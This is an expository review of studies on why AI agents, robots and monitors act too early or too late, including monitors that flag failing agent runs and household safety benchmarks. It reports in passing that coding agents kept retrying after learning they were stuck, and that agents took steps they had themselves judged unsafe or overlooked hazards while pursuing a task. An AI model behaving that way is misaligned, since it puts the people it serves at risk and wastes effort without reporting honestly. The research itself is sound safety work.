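In the first row, looking again took the agent from always succeeding to always failing, because the second round of reasoning took so long that the balloon moved out of reach. Looking again worked only when the balloon stayed still afterwards, since more evidence is useful only if it is still true when the action takes effect.

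Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second and avoided the problem, but it required code written for that task. Updating the position also can't correct the choice of action, so if a trading signal switches from "buy" to "sell", the agent has to decide again.

Agents can also save time by reasoning in advance. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) describes tests in which agents had 600 milliseconds to respond and often worked out the right action too late. Preparing responses to several possible screens ahead of time helped, but acting earlier didn't while the agent still had to generate its response at the moment of decision.

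Stale actions are also common in ordinary office software. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured them on 100 desktop tasks. With the usual cycle of looking, reasoning, acting and pausing, the screen had changed in 17.4% of steps so that the action was no longer valid when it took effect. In another 9.6%, the agent looked before the screen had finished responding to its last action. A longer pause makes this less frequent but wastes time whenever the screen is ready sooner.

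Su and colleagues added a small model that watches the screen continuously and can interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel an outdated action or wake the agent when the screen is ready. Outdated actions fell to 8.3% of steps and premature looks at the screen fell to 2.6%. The agent's success rate rose only slightly, from 66.3% to 68.0%, because most desktop screens don't change until the user acts and the agent can usually recover from a wasted step. On web pages that changed by themselves, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%.

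The watcher can interrupt the agent needlessly, which throws away reasoning the agent has already done. It also can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because each new look is out of date before the agent can use it. In that case, the agent needs to reason faster or have its response ready.

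## Why learned policies mistime their actions, and what corrects it

A *learned policy* is a rule for acting that comes from training rather than from an explicit calculation of probabilities and consequences. The driving models, video monitors and software agents described above follow such policies, and between them they act both too early and too late. Researchers have proposed several causes, some supported by experiments and others only plausible.

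### Nothing to lose by waiting

Suppose training gives a coding agent 1 point for a working repair and nothing for any other result, including an honest report that it is stuck. The agent should then retry a blocked edit even if the chance of success is one in a million. If training deducted 0.001 points per attempt, the agent should stop once the chance of success fell below about 0.1% per attempt. Penalizing delay but not false actions would cause haste, because the agent would score best by committing at the first reading.

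This is only a possible explanation for why coding agents made dozens of tool calls after finding out that they couldn't finish. A direct test would train the same model with and without a penalty for delay and compare when it stops. Other causes probably contribute, since giving agents a tool for asking for help more than halved those extra calls without any retraining. Penalizing delay only at test time may not be enough, because the smaller search agents kept searching even when each search carried a penalty.

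### Learning with a charge for delay

Penalizing delay wouldn't help much if learning itself caused the delay. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, Cooper and Meyn (2025) tested a learner on quickest change detection, where they could compare it with good known rules. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the true state directly.) Their agent receives a penalty of 1 unit for each reading it waits after onset and κ units for each reading it commits before onset. If κ is 10, committing three readings early carries the same penalty as committing 30 readings late.

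The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which estimates the future cost of each choice from experience. If x is the current CUSUM sum and x′ the sum after the next reading, the two costs are:

Q(commit, x) = κ × expected number of readings until onset

Q(wait, x) = probability that the danger has begun + E[min{Q(commit, x′), Q(wait, x′)}]

If the danger has already begun, the number of readings until onset is set to zero. After each simulated reading, the method moves its estimates towards the values that these equations imply. The trained agent commits as soon as the penalty for committing is no greater than the penalty for waiting. Without the penalty for delay, the probability would drop out of the second equation, and the agent could avoid all penalties by never committing.

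In the first experiment, the mean of the readings rose by half a standard deviation at onset. The learned policy was almost always a threshold on the CUSUM sum, and its average cost was within 3% of the best possible threshold's. This was also true when Cooper and Meyn built the sum from the wrong distributions, but even the best threshold on those sums performed poorly, so the learned policy did too.

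The learned policy did better than Shiryaev's rule, which assumes a constant chance of onset, when most dangers began early and the rest much later. When the agent received two CUSUM statistics, each built from a different wrong distribution, it also did better than the best threshold on either one for κ of 3 or more.

These results show that a learned policy need not act late, but the task was much easier than most real ones. The training data came from a simulator that supplied the moment of onset, so the method could correctly penalize every reading of delay. The agent also received the CUSUM statistic already computed and only had to learn how high it should be before acting. In every experiment, the onset was independent of the earlier readings, but in a real kitchen it may depend on them, because a cook might leave the pan when it has been quiet.

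Cooper and Meyn proved that the learned estimates for waiting and committing can grow without limit if they share the same features. Shorter training runs gave widely scattered thresholds, but this matters less than it might seem because performance changes little near the best threshold.

### An alarm that pays for delay

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) penalize delay in a messier problem, where a monitor reads a conversation or an AI agent's run turn by turn and raises an alarm if it predicts a failure. They used five datasets, covering customer support, appointment booking, requests for donations, app use and simulated household chores.

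Late alarms are partly unavoidable here. Three language models rated every turn of the failed runs and judged only 5–11% of turns highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first of these came 59–84% of the way through the run, depending on the dataset. An alarm halfway through a run may therefore be a guess.

One part of the monitor estimates the probability of failure. A separate policy decides when to raise the alarm, and training maximises:

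α × reward for a correct verdict − (1 − α) × charge for delay

The policy takes α as an input, so the user can set α after training. A higher α generally makes the alarm later and more accurate. Baidya and colleagues compared policies by *hypervolume*, a single number that combines accuracy and earliness across a range of settings. Their policy scored 3–42% higher than the better of two earlier learned rules that used the same failure estimates, and 1–14% higher than a simple threshold on those estimates.

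They also trained a policy to decide directly from the text, without a separate failure estimate. It had the same kind of penalty for delay but scored below the simple threshold on all five datasets. The learner therefore needed a good summary of the evidence as well as a penalty for delay. In Cooper and Meyn's experiments, the CUSUM statistic had provided that summary.

On customer-support conversations, 12.6% of the new policy's verdicts were wrong at the most accurate setting, compared with 18.7% for the simple threshold. These error rates combine false alarms and missed failures, so false alarms may have fallen by less. The training objective treats the two errors as equally bad, which amounts to a now-or-never threshold of 50% instead of the kitchen monitor's 1%. A kitchen monitor trained with this objective would therefore wait far too long.

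### Dangers that are rare in training

A model trained on data in which one case in 1,000 is dangerous learns to require strong evidence of danger. If it is then used where half the cases are dangerous, it will underestimate the odds of danger by a factor of 999. The kitchen monitor would need five extra net cues to make up for this, which would take about eight seconds. A model trained on equal numbers of accidents and safe clips will brake too readily in ordinary traffic. A designer who knows how common danger is in both the training data and actual use can correct either error by adding a constant to the model's log-odds.

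Errors are harder to correct when the model has rarely encountered the danger. Suppose a driver brakes for a stationary obstacle in one frame out of 10,000. A model that ignores the obstacle but copies the driver perfectly everywhere else still matches the driver 99.99% of the time, so training barely penalises the failure.

This could plausibly explain why Alpamayo failed to brake, because recorded driving contains few such obstacles. But the researchers corrected the model's plans at run time instead of retraining it, so their results don't show whether more examples would have fixed the problem. Retraining the model with obstacles added to some of its recordings would test this explanation.

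### Corrections that come too late

People often train robots by having an expert take control when the robot makes a mistake, and the robot later learns to copy what the expert did. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies what happens when the expert reacts late. If the expert takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the path.

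The test used a simulated humanoid robot, with a program acting as the expert. The program took over once the robot's recent errors added up to a set threshold, so raising the threshold delayed the corrections. With training sets of equal size, the measure of failed runs was 2.14 after prompt corrections, 4.33 after moderately late ones and 6.69 after very late ones.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the researchers varied the delay themselves. They found that late corrections produce worse policies, as measured by failures and overall reward. It is reasonable to infer that the robot had learned to act late, but they did not measure when it began to correct itself.

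Human experts supervising a simulated car also acted late. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as a policy improves and people begin to trust it.

The learner can also be misled when the expert doesn't intervene. An earlier method treats states without an intervention as good, except those shortly before one. When experts intervene late, many of these "good" states are dangerous. On a simulated motorway, the policy trained with this method drove faster than those trained with the other methods compared, and it crashed or left the road in every run.

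Zhu and colleagues correct for the delay by asking the expert to rate how late each intervention was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the failure). They then train a model to estimate how bad each action is. It learns that a stretch of driving that triggered an intervention was worse than one that didn't, if the expert was at least as tolerant of mistakes in the first case. The policy learns to copy the expert and to avoid actions the model estimates to be bad, including where the expert never intervened.

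| Simulated road | Runs ending in a crash or off the road, copying only | With the correction | Progress, copying only | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 34% | 510 units travelled | 928 units |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% | 61% completed | 72% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 40% | 52% completed | 51% |

The study doesn't count needless braking, but there is little sign that the car became overcautious. Average speed on the motorway fell by about 5%, and the completion rate at the junction barely changed. The size of the gain depended on the data. The motorway failure rate was 50% without extra recordings of unsupervised driving, and 58% when the delay ratings were imprecise.

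### When the task crowds out the hazard

An agent may also overlook a danger because it is working on another task. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models household tasks in simulated kitchens that contained hazards, such as a burner left on or a phone in the sink. It prompted them to deal with any hazard before continuing.

When the researchers showed Qwen 3 VL 32B the same scenes with a text description and asked about hazards, it identified 57.2% of them. When it acted as an agent with the same description, it took the right corrective action for only 19.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% and corrected 60.1%, but the researchers tested it on only 100 examples.

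Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to its surroundings while pursuing the goal. Most of the wrong actions were indeed steps towards the goal. But asking a model about hazards also prompts it to look for them, which could produce the same gap. Agents were also scored more strictly, because they had to choose the one correct action and label it as removing a hazard.

They then separated the two jobs. A second copy of the model acted as a safety judge and looked only for hazards, and the agent received its written verdict before choosing an action. The results for Qwen 3 VL 32B were:

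| Hazard | Corrected without the judge | Corrected with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Metal or flammable object in the microwave | 0.7% | 71.1% |
| Phone, book or paper towels in the sink | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Open cabinet | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Open refrigerator | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Object on a dirty floor | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Burner left on | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Average | 19.7% | 32.5% |

The first two rows fit the idea that the task had drawn the agent's attention away from the hazard. The results for the last two hazards don't, because relieving the agent of looking for hazards should not have made it worse at dealing with a lit burner. The judge's verdict may have distracted or misled the agent. Using the judge only for the hazards where it helped would have raised the average to 39.8%, but a designer would have to identify those hazards in advance.

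The judge also makes false actions more likely, since it reported a hazard in 57.0% of the steps that had none. Suppose the agent interrupted its task whenever the judge reported a hazard, and that missing a hazard was 99 times as bad as a needless interruption. The judge would then be worthwhile only if more than about one step in 23 contained a hazard. In practice the agent may ignore many of the false reports, as it ignored some of the correct ones.

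### How people misjudge change

People also have trouble with timing. In the experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), participants saw balls drawn from a mostly red bin that could change to a mostly blue one at any moment. They reacted mainly to the colours they saw and paid too little attention to how different the bins were and how often changes happened.

This causes errors in both directions. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the red bin is 60% red, the blue bin is 60% blue and the chance of a change is 2% per draw, the probability that the bin has changed is only 3%. If the bins are 90% red and 90% blue and the chance of a change is 20%, the probability is 69%. Someone who answers "30%" in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second. Massey and Wu found that overreaction was most common when changes were rare and the evidence was weak, and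 underreaction was most common when changes were frequent and the evidence was strong.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured the effect of evidence strength separately. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. The strength of the evidence is the size of its log-likelihood ratio, and their results fit the formula:

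perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People overreacted to cards that pointed to the right deck less than 64% of the time and underreacted to more reliable ones. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and in the prices of stock-index options, where far more money was at stake.

A person with this bias who added up the kitchen monitor's cues would treat each cue's strength as 1.13 instead of 1.386. They would then wait for seven net cues instead of five, and the average delay would rise from 7.8 readings to 11.1. If a cue appeared in 52% of dangerous readings and 48% of safe ones, the same person would overrate it and act on about 60% of the evidence required.

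Learned policies show a similar mixture of errors. Video monitors often warned too early about ordinary traffic, where the evidence of danger was weak, while coding agents kept trying after a single conclusive error message. The similarity is only a hypothesis, because the two groups of studies used different models, tasks and penalties. A better test would give one model both weak and strong evidence, each of known strength, keep the penalties the same and compare its actions with those implied by Bayes' rule.

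People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. A language model could learn this preference for inaction from human writing, which would make it slow to intervene. But this preference can't explain early warnings, and a model's answers to moral questions may not predict its actions well, because agents often took steps they had judged unsafe.

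Practice doesn't always correct people's errors. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), participants improved significantly in some of 12 environments and hardly at all in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was. A policy may likewise improve little with training if its outcomes depend largely on chance.

### Warning early to offset slow computing

Even a policy with good judgement will act late if it takes too long to compute. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast model with a slower one to detect unsafe actions by household robots. The fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, while a yellow label sends the last few frames to the slow model for closer analysis. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps labelling new frames and can still stop the robot.

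They tested the pair on 438 simulated or computer-generated videos. The table compares it with the fast model alone and with InternVL3.5-8B, which had the highest overall safety score:

| Timing of the alarm | Fast model alone | Fast and slow models | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible move towards danger | 45.0% | 24.9% | 53.9% |
| In the best window | 12.8% | 15.1% | 22.2% |
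| Late, but before the harm was unavoidable | 7.3% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| After the harm was unavoidable | 5.3% | 15.8% | 5.5% |
| No alarm before impact | 29.7% | 32.2% | 8.7% |

Adding the slow model cut premature alarms by 20 percentage points. But the share of alarms that were too late to prevent the harm, or hadn't been raised by the time of impact, rose from 35% to 48%. The slow model therefore made the system more cautious about raising an alarm as well as more accurate. Because every video contains a hazard, the test can't measure how often the system would stop a robot that was behaving safely.

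The pair took 3.10 seconds to compute an answer, almost the same as the fast model alone and half as long as a larger model that did both jobs. Pu and colleagues found that the pair's alarms were 2.39 seconds early on average, and argue that this offsets most of the computing time. But an average can hide large errors in both directions, and they note that hazards in changing scenes typically unfold within a second. Taking more frames didn't solve the problem, as the safety score peaked at five frames a second and fell slightly at ten, where the extra frames were largely redundant and caused more false triggers.

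Deliberately warning early also means acting on less evidence. To make up for 3.1 seconds of computing time, the kitchen monitor would have to lower its threshold from five net cues to three, which would cause 17 times as many false alarms.
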